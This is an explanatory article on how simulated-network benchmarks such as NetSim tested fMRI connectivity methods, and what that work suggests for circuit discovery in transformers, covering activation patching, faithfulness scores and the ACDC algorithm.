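# What simulated-network validation in neuroscience teaches circuit discovery in language models

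## Inferring a network's wiring in brains and in transformers

Network inference is the problem of working out which parts of a system influence which others. Neuroscientists face this problem when they have recorded activity from many neurons or brain regions but have no diagram of the connections among them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. They face a version of the same problem in circuit discovery, the search for the small set of parts inside a language model that produces a particular behaviour.

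Checking the result is hard in both fields because nobody knows the correct answer for a human brain or a large language model. Researchers therefore usually test their methods on networks whose wiring they set themselves. Neuroscientists have done this with simulated brain networks for more than two decades. Interpretability researchers now do something similar with transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, which they build or train to contain a known circuit. Both groups score a method by how closely its answer matches the known wiring, which is called the ground truth.

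### Three kinds of connectivity

"Connectivity" has three meanings in neuroscience, which an example with three brain regions can distinguish. Suppose nerve fibres run from region A to regions B and C, but none run between B and C.

Structural connectivity is the anatomy, here the two bundles of fibres. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, define functional connectivity as statistical dependence between two neural systems, whatever its cause. Because A drives both B and C, the activity of B and C rises and falls together, and a correlation analysis finds functional connections in all three pairs. Effective connectivity is the influence one system exerts over another. Stimulating A produces a response in B and C, but stimulating B produces none in C, so the effective connections run from A to B and from A to C.

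Structural and effective connectivity coincide in this example, but they often differ, as when a fibre is present but currently transmits very little. Laasch, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity*, point out that anatomy changes slowly if at all, while effective connectivity can differ between rest and a task.

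False links like the one between B and C are common. A region that drives two others is a confounder, and Reid, Headley and colleagues (2019), in *Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation*, rate confounding as perhaps the biggest barrier to progress in the field. Correlation also gives no direction, since B correlates with A exactly as much as A with B. One common remedy is partial correlation, which subtracts from each pair of signals whatever the other recorded signals can explain. This removes the link between B and C, but only if A was recorded. If B and C instead independently drive A, the same subtraction creates a false link between B and C where plain correlation had correctly found none.

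Intervention avoids much of this. *Effective connectivity* (Valdes-Sosa, Roebroeck and colleagues, 2011) separates two ideas of cause that analysts tend to confuse: temporal precedence, where A's past helps predict B's future, and physical influence, where changing A changes B. When an experimenter fixes a node's activity, nothing else can influence that node, so the downstream activity provides information that passive recording cannot.

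In people, though, researchers can rarely intervene on chosen regions, and they cannot read the wiring directly. Tracing connections at the level of synapses requires slicing dead tissue and imaging it with electron microscopes. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male* (2025) mapped 166,691 neurons in one fruit fly's central nervous system. The imaging took seven microscopes 13 months, and correcting the computer's tracing took an estimated 44 person-years. The specimen filled 0.082 cubic millimetres, and *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* (2026) puts the current limit for this kind of imaging at about one cubic millimetre. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) estimates that a human brain has about 850,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Brain scans of living people can trace the large fibre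 tracts approximately. To learn more, researchers infer the wiring from activity, often measured with functional MRI. It records the BOLD signal, a slow change in blood oxygen that follows neural activity. Analysts commonly average that signal over a region of interest (ROI) and treat the region as a single node.

### A transformer as a graph

A transformer first turns each token, a word or a fragment of one, into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers that follow as communicating through a shared channel called the residual stream, which is the sum of the original token vectors and everything earlier layers have added. The layers contain attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which transform the contents of each position separately. Each of these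 components takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its output back through another. After the last layer, a final map converts the stream into logits, the scores for each possible next token.

This layout forms a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge is the path by which one component's output enters another's input. A component receives only what earlier components have added, so every edge runs from earlier to later and the graph has no loops. By contrast, Friston and colleagues describe coupling in the brain as largely reciprocal.

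GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that circuit researchers use often, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, with roughly 32,000 edges when the token input and output logits are counted as nodes (Khadka, 2026, *MechRL*). There are so many edges because each component can read anything that earlier components added to the residual stream. A head in the last of the twelve layers has 144 possible sources: the token input, 132 earlier heads and 11 earlier MLP blocks. Analysts count the head's query, key and value inputs separately, which gives it 432 incoming edges. The query and key determine which tokens the head draws on, and the value determines what information it moves.

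### Why the weights are not enough

Anyone with a copy of GPT-2 small can read every weight in it. These weights are the transformer's complete and exact structural connectivity, which no neuroscientist has for a mammal. Some things about the network still have to be inferred, which may seem odd.

The shape of the graph helps very little, since almost every component connects to almost every later one. Connection sizes look more promising. Because the residual stream is linear, Elhage and colleagues could multiply one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights to get a "virtual weight", which measures how strongly the later layer takes in the earlier one's output. A large virtual weight should mark an important connection.

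A large weight in a transformer often does not mean that the connection matters to the output. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer and computed its virtual weights. The model can finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is a side effect of fitting many associations into a stream of only 256 dimensions, and other paths outweigh it. Removing the 70 per cent of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only about 0.01 nats. For a feature that responded to Chinese text, the largest weights did point to sensible continuations, but someone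 who has only the weights cannot tell this case from that of "IN".

Attention adds a further difficulty because each head recomputes which tokens to draw on for every prompt. A path that supplies the answer in one sentence may supply nothing relevant in another, so the paths that produce a given behaviour depend on both the weights and the inputs.

Neuroscience has a close parallel in the worm *C. elegans*, whose 300 or so neurons have had a published wiring diagram for nearly 40 years. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons one at a time in 113 worms while recording the others, and measured 23,433 pairs. Only 6 per cent passed their strict test for a functional connection, and a large fraction of the pairs with a direct synapse were functionally unconnected. A simulation based on the wiring diagram predicted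 the sizes of the responses less accurately than guessing the average for every pair. Fitting the simulation's connection strengths and signs to the data improved the predictions, but agreement stayed poor. This is partly because worm neurons also signal by releasing chemicals outside their synapses, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. A transformer has no such hidden channel, and its weights give the strengths and signs of its connections. The gap between structure and function is therefore narrower in a transformer than in a worm, but the "utions" weight shows that it exists.

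### Circuits, patching and faithfulness

A circuit is a small subgraph of the computation graph that is said to produce a particular behaviour. The standard example is indirect object identification. Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which Khadka calls the clean input, GPT-2 small should continue with "John". The corrupted input changes the second "Mary" to "John", so the right answer becomes "Mary". The rest of the prompt stays the same, so any difference inside the model between the two runs has to do with who is giving and who is receiving.

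In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations, the numbers that each component outputs. The researcher then runs the model on one prompt again, but replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the other prompt. Suppose that on the clean prompt the logit for "John" exceeds the logit for "Mary" by 4. If replacing a certain head's activation with its corrupted value cuts that lead to 1, the head matters. If the lead stays at 4, this test has found no role for it.

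Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to show which clean activations were necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to show which are sufficient to restore it. A component can pass one test and fail the other, so the claim that a head "is in the circuit" is incomplete unless it specifies which test the head passed.

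Ablation removes a component's contribution and replaces it with something else. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists the replacements in use: zero, the component's average over a dataset, or its value on a different prompt, which is called resampling. Noising is ablation by resampling. Its defenders argue that zeros and averages push the model into internal states that no real prompt would produce, so the resulting damage may be due more to the unusual state than to the missing component. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for circuit discovery, warns that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of competing discovery methods.

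With a candidate circuit in hand, the researcher ablates everything outside it and checks whether the behaviour survives. The degree to which it does is the circuit's faithfulness. Khadka measures it by comparing the circuit's predictions with the full model's:

*f* = 1 − KL / KL_cut

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. KL_cut is the same divergence when every edge is removed. If KL_cut is 5 and KL is 0.25, then *f* is 0.95. The complete model always scores 1, so researchers look for a circuit that is small as well as faithful.

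### How far the comparison between the fields goes

Interpretability researchers have looked to neuroscience for some time. In 2020, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and colleagues asked what would emerge if people spent thousands of hours tracing the neurons of an artificial network and their connections. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on the exchange between the two fields, calls the resulting programme a sort of connectomics for artificial systems. The essay is fairly pessimistic because, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit completely grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and an intervention can lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong subnetwork.

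*A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 workshop paper, matches a transformer's weights to structural connectivity in the brain, correlations between its activations to functional connectivity, and patching to effective connectivity. The paper argues that anyone who borrows a tool from network neuroscience should first declare what the nodes and edges are, which prompts define the graph, and which null model, or chance baseline, applies. It reports no experiments on transformers and states that neuroscience results do not automatically transfer to them.

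That caution is justified because, as the paper notes, transformers are fully observable and brains are only partly so. In the three-region example, the problem came from region A, which a brain scanner might miss. An analyst can record every activation in a transformer and overwrite any of them. Some errors found in neuroscience may therefore not arise in transformers, but finding out which ones requires testing them on transformers.

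### Testing a method against known wiring

To test an inference method, the experimenter chooses a network, generates data from it, runs the method on the data without revealing the wiring, and scores the result against it. In the three-region example above, plain correlation would link all three pairs, finding the two real connections but adding a false one and giving no directions. Neuroscientists have run such tests at scale on simulated fMRI, most influentially with the NetSim datasets. The counterpart for language models is the planted circuit, which the experimenter builds or trains into a transformer and then tries to recover with a discovery algorithm.

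A good method must detect true connections (sensitivity) and distinguish them from other possibilities (selectivity). Correlation in simulated fMRI data rises when region A drives region B, so it is sensitive to that connection, but it also rises when B drives A, so it cannot establish the direction. Reid and colleagues ask for tests of both properties. They also want the tests to include confounders, such as head movement in the scanner, because there is little reason to trust a method that has not been tested against a plausible source of false connections.

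Validating an inference method on simulated networks rests on two assumptions. The first is that the simulated network resembles the real one in the respects that matter. Laasch and colleagues compared several inference methods on simulated networks with known wiring and found that the best method depended on the kind of network. In sparse, nonlinear networks with delays between nodes, the most reliable reconstruction came from combining a method based on time-lagged correlation with one based on the signals' rates of change. In linear networks without delays, the method based on rates of change did better on its own, recovering the wiring almost perfectly even when the networks were large and dense. A researcher who had run only one of these simulations would have recommended the wrong method for the other kind of network. Reid and colleagues observe that a simple simulation may omit a detail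 that would have changed the outcome, but making it more detailed means filling gaps in biological knowledge with further guesses.

The second assumption is that there is one right answer. A simulated brain network has a single wiring matrix, but the data may not be enough to identify it. Laasch and colleagues note that recovering a system's connections from its activity generally has no unique solution. The assumption is more doubtful for transformers, because a circuit is whatever subgraph meets the researcher's criteria, and more than one may do so. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticizes the usual workflow for averaging scores over all the prompts for a task and returning one circuit, without checking that the model processes those prompts in the same way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted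 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five language models and found that circuits with different edges carried out the same computation. They compare this to degeneracy in biology, where different structures can do the same job. If a model with a planted circuit has such alternatives, an algorithm that returns one of them will be penalized for every edge that differs from the planted circuit.

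## How simulated brain scans were used to test connectivity methods

By 2011 many laboratories were estimating brain networks from fMRI scans, using methods from simple correlation to models of a whole network. Hardly anyone had checked those methods against a network with known wiring. In *Network modelling methods for FMRI*, Smith, Miller and colleagues (2011) simulated scans of networks with known wiring under 28 sets of conditions and ran the methods on them. The Oxford group behind the work still distributes the simulated data, called NetSim, along with the true wiring, on FMRIB's *NetSim* web page.

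Several methods were good at detecting which regions were connected. Working out which region drove which was much harder, and methods that relied on timing did very poorly. In *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms of Mind using fMRI*, Ramsey, Sanchez Romero and Glymour count 35 methods in the study and conclude that none identified directions accurately. Ramsey also co-wrote the study.

### From a wiring matrix to a simulated scan

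NetSim's generator is a dynamic causal model (DCM), a set of equations for how brain regions drive one another and how that activity becomes a BOLD signal. The neural part fits on one line:

*dz/dt* = σ*Az* + *Cu*

Sanchez-Romero, Ramsey and colleagues (2019) later reused the generator and explained the symbols in *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series*. The vector *z* holds the current neural activity of every region, and *dz/dt* is how fast that activity is changing. The matrix *A* contains the influence of each region on each other region, with a zero wherever there is no connection. *A* is the ground truth that a method has to recover. The vector *u* is input from outside the network, and *C* determines which regions receive it. The constant σ sets the speed of the whole system.

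Suppose region 1 drives region 2 with a strength of 0.5. Every region also has −1 on the diagonal of *A*, which makes its activity fade when nothing drives it. While region 2 has no outside input of its own, the equation for it becomes

*dz*₂*/dt* = σ(0.5*z*₁ − *z*₂)

Region 2 therefore moves towards half of region 1's level. If σ is 20 per second, region 2 covers about 63 per cent of the distance in 50 milliseconds. Smith and colleagues set the average neural lag at about 50 milliseconds, towards the upper end of the realistic range, to give timing-based methods a good chance.

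The simulated subjects are at rest, so no task drives the network. Each region has its own input that switches on and off at random, staying on for about 2.5 seconds at a time and off for about 10. *Directed functional connectivity using dynamic graphical models*, which uses the same procedure, adds noise to this input at one-twentieth of the neural amplitude.

A second equation turns neural activity into the BOLD signal:

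*y* = *g*(*z*, θ) + noise

The function *g* is the balloon model, which describes how blood flow and oxygen respond to neural activity, and θ contains the properties of the blood vessels. In an adult brain the response peaks three to six seconds after the neurons fire, so it blurs events from different moments. The delay also varies between regions, which NetSim simulates with a standard deviation of half a second.

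In most of the simulations, the scanner takes a measurement every 3 seconds for 10 minutes, giving 200 time points per region, according to *Learning Effective Connectivity Network Structure from fMRI Data*. A few simulations sample every quarter of a second. *Bayesian Estimation of Conditional Independence Graphs Improves Functional Connectivity Estimates* (Hinne, Janssen and colleagues, 2015) reports 28 simulations, each with 50 simulated subjects and a network of 5, 10, 15 or 50 regions, and recordings of 50 to 10,000 time points. It also reports that more than half of the simulations add a complication, such as an input shared by several regions, or signals mixed between regions to imitate badly drawn regions of interest.

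The wiring was fairly simple. Only two of the 28 simulations contained feedback loops, and all but one used only positive connections, in which more activity in one region produces more in the next. The 50-region network consisted of ten clusters of five. *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging* (Bielczyk, Uithol and colleagues, 2019) adds that the noise was low compared with real scans. NetSim was an easy test in these respects, so the methods' failures on it are more informative than their successes.

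### Correlation and partial correlation with three regions

An example with three regions shows how large the false links from correlation and partial correlation can be. Let X drive Z and Z drive Y, with a coefficient of 0.8 on each link and every signal scaled to a variance of 1. The correlation is 0.8 between X and Z and between Z and Y. X and Y have no direct connection, but their correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. An analyst who draws a link wherever the correlation exceeds 0.5 will connect all three pairs.

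The formula for partial correlation is

*r*(XY given Z) = [*r*(XY) − *r*(XZ)*r*(ZY)] / √{[1 − *r*(XZ)²][1 − *r*(ZY)²]}

In the chain, the top of the fraction is 0.64 − 0.64, so the partial correlation is zero and the false link disappears.

Now let X and Y be independent and let both drive Z, so that Z = X + Y + noise, where X, Y and the noise each have a variance of 1. X and Y are uncorrelated, and plain correlation correctly leaves them unconnected. Z has a variance of 3, so its correlation with either of them is 1/√3, or about 0.58. The partial correlation of X and Y is then

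(0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = −0.5

When two unrelated regions, X and Y, both influence a third region, Z, controlling for Z can create a strong false link between X and Y. The link appears because if Z is high and X is low, Y is probably high. Statisticians call Z a collider and the false association Berkson's paradox.

| Wiring | True X–Y link | Correlation of X and Y | Partial correlation given Z |
|---|---|---|---|
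| X → Z → Y | None | 0.64 | 0 |
| X → Z ← Y | None | 0 | −0.5 |

Each method therefore fails on the wiring that the other handles correctly. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues consider this reason enough not to use either for causal inference. They note that the errors can be very large when X and Y have several intermediates or several common targets.

For larger networks, analysts compute every partial correlation at once. They invert the covariance matrix to get *K*, then calculate −*k*ᵢⱼ/√(*k*ᵢᵢ*k*ⱼⱼ) for each pair of regions *i* and *j*. This requires a lot of data. For example, the covariance matrix from a scan with 200 regions and 100 time points cannot be inverted. Even when the matrix can be inverted, noise produces small non-zero partial correlations between regions that are not connected.

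Regularised inverse covariance deals with both problems by penalising every connection. It finds the *K* that maximises the fit to the data minus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This shrinks weak entries to zero, but the analyst has to choose λ. When Hinne and colleagues applied the method to a five-region NetSim scan with λ at 100, it kept a false link between regions 1 and 4. Raising λ to 10,000 removed that link, but also made the true connection between regions 1 and 5 look weaker than it was. A second false link, between regions 3 and 5, hardly changed.

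### Methods that look for direction

Neither correlation nor partial correlation gives direction. The other families in the study try to find it in different ways.

Bayes net methods represent the network as a set of arrows without loops and look for the arrangement that matches the independences in the data. One of the best known, the PC algorithm, tests whether each pair of regions is independent, first without controlling for other regions and then controlling for small groups of them. It removes the link whenever it finds independence. In the collider example, it removes the link between X and Y at the first stage, so it avoids the mistake that partial correlation makes.

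The same tests sometimes reveal direction. If X and Y are independent until the analyst controls for Z, both arrows must point into Z. But in the chain X → Z → Y, the reverse chain Y → Z → X and the fork X ← Z → Y, X and Y are correlated and become independent given Z, so the tests cannot distinguish these three networks however long the recording is. As Bielczyk and colleagues explain, many Bayes net algorithms therefore return a set of networks that fit the data equally well, and one wrong arrow can lead to other wrong arrows.

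Granger causality uses time. The analyst predicts region Y's activity from its own past, then adds the past of region X:

*Y*ₜ = *aY*ₜ₋₁ + *bX*ₜ₋₁ + noise

X is said to "Granger-cause" Y if predictions of Y based on both signals' pasts are significantly better than predictions based on Y's past alone. Transfer entropy applies the same idea without assuming a straight-line relationship. It measures how much X's past reduces uncertainty about Y, beyond what Y's own past provides. When the signals follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the two methods are equivalent.

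LiNGAM, short for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, ignores time and infers causal direction from the shape of the noise. Bielczyk and colleagues illustrate it with the age and length of fish. Age influences length, and when length is plotted against age, the scatter around the line is about the same for young and old fish. When age is plotted against length, the scatter is small for short fish and large for long ones. The leftover noise is unrelated to the predictor only when the predictor is the cause. This test fails when the relationship is linear and the noise is Gaussian, because the leftover noise then looks equally unrelated to the predictor in both directions. BOLD signals are only mildly non-Gaussian, so they give LiNGAM little information about causal direction.

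Patel's tau infers the direction of influence between two regions that an earlier step has linked. The analyst sets a threshold above which a region counts as active, then compares how often Y is active when X is with how often X is active when Y is. Suppose X is active at 100 time points, Y at 140, and both together at 80. Y is active at 80 per cent of X's active time points, but X is active at only 57 per cent of Y's. On Bielczyk and colleagues' account, this points to X driving Y, since Y responds to X but also to other things. Both percentages have the same numerator, the 80 shared time points, so the comparison depends only on which region is active more often. This is weak evidence of cause, because anything else that changes how often a region crosses the threshold can reverse the inferred direction.

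### What NetSim found

Smith and colleagues scored how well each method detected connections separately from how well it detected their directions. C-sensitivity, which ignores direction, is the fraction of true connections that a method rates as stronger than 95 per cent of the connections that do not exist. D-accuracy is the fraction of true connections whose direction the method gets right, so guessing scores about 50 per cent. The researchers also shuffled the region labels between subjects, which destroys any real relationship between regions, to find out what results each method would give by chance.

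| Method | Detecting connections | Detecting directions |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Quite successful, but adds indirect links | Cannot do so |
| Partial correlation, regularised inverse covariance | Among the best | Cannot do so |
| Bayes nets | Several among the best | Poor |
| Granger causality and other lag-based methods | Very poor | Poor |
| LiNGAM | Less sensitive | Better with very long recordings |
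| Patel's tau | Depends on an earlier step | Best of those tested |

These rankings hold for good-quality data. The most damaging complication was using regions of interest that did not match the real functional regions, which undermined every family of methods.

Partial correlation did well partly because of the wiring Smith and colleagues chose. Ramsey and colleagues point out that NetSim's networks contained few colliders like the one in the example above, where two unconnected regions drive a third. In a benchmark full of colliders, partial correlation would have produced many more false links, and a different method might have scored best. Partial correlation's good score therefore applies to networks that resemble NetSim's.

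Assessments of Patel's tau also differ. Smith and colleagues call it "reasonably successful" at finding directions, while Ramsey and colleagues say only that it may be an exception to the general failure. On the 50-region simulation, *A Functional Data Method for Causal Dynamic Network Modeling of Task-Related fMRI* reports an AUC of 0.55 for Patel's tau in recovering the wiring matrix, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A newer method, which fits a model of the underlying neural activity, scored 0.95. AUC and d-accuracy measure different things, so the 0.55 does not contradict the original result, but it does show that Patel's tau could reconstruct little of a 50-region network.

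An error in NetSim affected the same comparison. Researchers usually filter slow drifts out of BOLD signals, and NetSim's filter was supposed to remove only fluctuations slower than one cycle every 200 seconds. FMRIB (2012) found that in the two simulations with quarter-second sampling, the filter had removed everything slower than one cycle every 17 seconds. After the correction, the main conclusions stood, but Patel's tau and LiNGAM became somewhat better at finding the direction of connections. A likely explanation, from Sanchez-Romero and colleagues, is that the type of filter used in NetSim makes BOLD signals more Gaussian, which erases some of the information such methods depend on.

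### Why timing failed

Timing-based methods did so badly because the BOLD signal is slow. NetSim's average neural lag was 50 milliseconds, but measurements were usually 3 seconds apart. The influence that Granger causality is meant to detect is over long before the next measurement.

The delay between neural activity and the blood response also varies between regions, which adds to the difficulty. If the delays in two regions vary independently and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a second, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.7 seconds. A region that becomes active 50 milliseconds before another will show its BOLD response first only about 53 per cent of the time. When the driving region has the slower blood response, Granger causality can infer the wrong direction of influence.

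Researchers have argued over this result ever since. Bielczyk and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that Granger causality can still be informative, particularly if scanners sample more than ten times a second. They also cite a study in which the links Granger causality found in fMRI matched those from magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields with much finer timing. But another group found that Granger causality applied to real scans mostly picked out major arteries and veins as the brain's causal hubs, because it was detecting a real sequence in time produced by pulsing blood.

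The idea behind these methods may work better when the recording is fast enough to track neural activity. Successful applications to electrical and magnetic recordings typically use lags of less than 100 milliseconds. Researchers have also tested transfer entropy on a simulated network of 1,000 spiking neurons, where no blood response comes between the activity and the data. Other simulation tests have been broader than NetSim, including one that ran 42 methods on more than 10,000 simulated datasets.

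DCM is hard to compare fairly with the other methods on NetSim's data. It can be used in reverse, to infer wiring from BOLD signals, and is very popular in fMRI research for this purpose. But NetSim's data came from a DCM, so the method would have started with the right equations and the others would not. *Network discovery with DCM* reports a test of this kind, in which the procedure chose the correct network in all 200 simulations and so compared favourably with NetSim's results. This shows that the fitting procedure works when its model of the brain is true, but not how well it would work on a brain that follows other equations.

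### Recovering directions by pooling subjects

A typical NetSim scan had only 200 time points from a single subject. Smith and colleagues noticed that LiNGAM did much better with longer recordings and suggested analysing subjects as a group. Ramsey, Hanson and Glymour did this later in 2011. They wrote in their paper's title that multi-subject search "correctly identifies causal connections and most causal directions" in the NetSim models.

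The first of the analysis's two stages looked for connections using IMaGES, a Bayes net method that scores each candidate network on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. IMaGES computes the score separately for each subject and then averages the results. A chance correlation in one person's scan is unlikely to recur in the others, so averaging removes most false links.

Ramsey, Hanson and Glymour used the shape of the signals' distributions to infer the directions of connections. A sum of independent non-Gaussian quantities is closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves. Suppose Y is the sum of X's influence and some strongly non-Gaussian noise. Subtracting X's influence from Y leaves only the noise. If the analyst has the direction backwards and subtracts Y's influence from X, the remainder is a mixture and looks more Gaussian. Ramsey, Hanson and Glymour therefore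 chose the directions that left the least Gaussian remainders. Bielczyk and colleagues put the accuracy of this technique on NetSim at close to 100 per cent.

Ramsey and colleagues later used the NetSim code to simulate a much larger network, with 500 regions and 621 connections, and analysed five simulated subjects both singly and together. For single subjects, the PC algorithm found 49 per cent of the true connections. When the five were pooled, it found all the true connections, and only 2 per cent of the connections it reported were false.

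The accuracy of the inferred directions depended more on the method. One non-Gaussian rule, R3, correctly oriented 94 per cent of the true connections that PC had found in single subjects, and 100 per cent in the pooled data. Patel's tau improved only from 72 to 76 per cent. More data reduces random error, so the errors that Patel's tau still made on the pooled data probably come from the rule itself.

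Hyvärinen and Smith found a simpler way to use non-Gaussian signals in 2013. Their method, pairwise likelihood ratios, compares two averages for each connected pair. Suppose X drives Y with a coefficient of 0.5, both signals have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and X is skewed so that the average of X³ is 1. The average of X²Y is then 0.5, while the average of XY² is 0.5², or 0.25. The driver is the signal that is squared in the larger average, which here is X. Bielczyk and colleagues report that the method got as many as 84 per cent of connections right across the NetSim data and clearly beat chance in all but one of the 28 simulations. When they wrote, nobody had validated it on real scans.

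The original conclusion that fMRI data reveal little about direction was therefore too strong for NetSim's own data. Direction could be recovered, but only with longer recordings, gentler filtering and methods that Smith and colleagues had not tested. Another group that pooled data for LiNGAM needed about 5,000 time points, equivalent to 25 of NetSim's standard scans, to bring both missed and false connections down to 5 per cent.

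Pooling also assumes that all subjects share the same pattern of connections. NetSim's simulated subjects do, so averaging across them brings out a network that exists in each one, but a group of people may not. Ramsey and colleagues list differences between subjects among the unsolved problems with real scans. If two people are wired differently, a pooled analysis may return a network that neither of them has.

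### Adding feedback loops

Because few of NetSim's networks had feedback, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues simulated 18 networks with feedback loops. In some, two regions influenced each other directly, while in others the influence passed through several regions before returning to the first.

They kept the NetSim generator but changed the sampling interval to 1.2 seconds, which gave 500 time points per 10-minute scan. Joining ten scans gave each method 5,000 time points. Before joining the scans, they subtracted each region's average from each scan, because two regions that are unrelated within every scan can appear correlated in the joined data if their averages differ from scan to scan.

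The group also introduced two methods. One of them, FASK, first finds undirected connections with an adapted version of the PC algorithm's search. For each connected pair of regions, X and Y, it then calculates the correlation over the whole recording, over the moments when X is above its average, and over the moments when Y is above its average. If both restricted correlations differ significantly from the overall one, FASK draws arrows both ways. Otherwise it draws a single arrow from the region whose above-average moments show the stronger association. The reasoning is that an effect tends to be high when its cause is high, but can also be high for other reasons.

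The second method, Two-Step, also starts with undirected connections. It then looks for the matrix of directed influences whose subtraction from the signals leaves remainders as independent of one another as possible. Its equations include a term for unrecorded common causes, while most competing methods assume there are none.

Averaged over all the simulations, several methods had more than 80 per cent precision on directions, the share of the arrows a method draws that are correct. Only FASK and Two-Step also had more than 80 per cent recall, the share of true arrows that a method finds. Granger causality did far better than in NetSim and found most of the connections, probably helped by the longer recordings and faster sampling. It mainly erred by mistaking one-way connections for two-way ones.

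None of the seven methods that can detect two-way connections did well when one direction was positive and the other negative. In that case, one region raises activity in a second region, which suppresses activity in the first, and the two influences can cancel so completely that the regions look unrelated. This is a serious gap because brains contain many such inhibitory connections at the level of single cells.

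Sanchez-Romero and colleagues next tried FASK and Two-Step on networks based on the wiring of the macaque cortex, which anatomists had mapped by injecting tracers into the brain. The share of connections that each method found, regardless of direction, fell sharply in the largest network:

| Macaque network | Regions | Directed connections | Found by FASK | Found by Two-Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
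| Thinned-out version | 28 | 52 | 84% | 82% |
| Long-range connections only | 67 | 161 | 24% | 84% |
| Complete network | 91 | 1,615 | 1% | 27% |

The connections in the two larger networks were also very weak, which made them hard to detect. In a network with many loops, activity can amplify itself and grow without limit, so the researchers had to keep the connections weak for the simulation to remain stable. FASK reported few connections, but almost all of them were real. Quadrupling the data to 20,000 time points raised its recall on the long-range network from 26 to 58 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that real brains may combine strong connections with stability, in which case the task would be easier than in their simulation.

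The thinned-out network had stronger connections but caused a different problem. Two-Step found 82 per cent of its connections, but only 52 per cent of the arrows it drew were right. The simulated signals in this network happened to be closer to Gaussian than those in the others, and the researchers think this left both methods without the non-Gaussian signal they need to infer direction. The accuracy of the directions therefore depended more on how Gaussian the signals were than on the number of regions.

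The high scores are also partly due to tuning. Each method has settings that the analyst must choose, such as how strong the evidence must be before it accepts a connection. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues picked the best settings using separate simulated data for which they knew the true connections. This was fair to the competing methods, but the best settings varied widely between networks. FASK's significance threshold for two-way connections was one in ten million on the thinned-out macaque network and one in ten on the long-range network. A neuroscientist with a real scan can't choose settings this way, because the true connections are unknown, and will probably get lower accuracy than the simulations gave.

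NetSim's warning about timing has lasted despite these advances. The FSL Course's *Resting-State fMRI* (2026), which trains researchers to use a common brain-scan analysis package, still cites Smith and colleagues when it advises against Granger causality and other lag-based methods. Its slides present partial correlation as the way to remove indirect links, with a warning about colliders. They also describe the direction of a connection as hard to estimate from BOLD data, and raise the possibility that one-way arrows are too simple a picture of a resting brain.

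## How circuit discovery algorithms score the parts of a transformer

A circuit discovery algorithm has far more to work from than the methods in the NetSim study, which had only recordings. The researcher supplies the model, its computation graph, a set of clean prompts that produce the behaviour of interest, a corrupted version of each prompt, and a metric for the behaviour, such as the difference between two logits. The algorithm returns either a circuit or a score for every edge, which the researcher can use to assemble a circuit.

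The obvious approach is to patch each edge in turn and record how much the metric changes. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 edges, so this takes about that many runs of the model for every pair of prompts. Larger models have millions of edges. Some algorithms do roughly one run per edge, and others estimate the effects with less computation.

### ACDC: removing one edge at a time

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, automates a search that researchers used to do by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduced it in 2023, sets out these steps:

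1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation.
2. Start with the complete graph, at the output node.
3. Take one edge into that node and replace what it carries with the corrupted activation. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the altered graph.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold, τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
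5. After testing every edge into the node, move back to the next node, and continue until the input.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence has reached 0.20. ACDC removes an edge if corrupting it raises the divergence to 0.21, but keeps an edge that raises it to 0.32. ACDC measures each increase relative to the current graph rather than the full model, so small increases add up. Fifty removals that each raise the divergence by 0.01 would all pass the test, but together they would raise it by 0.5. ACDC also never returns to an edge it has removed, so testing the edges in a different order can produce a different circuit, as happened in one of the paper's experiments.

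In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept only 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. It was worse at finding components that make the right answer less likely, such as the heads in the indirect object identification circuit that lower the logit of the correct name. ACDC found these heads only with very small thresholds. If the metric is the logit difference, removing such a head improves the score, so the head looks unnecessary.

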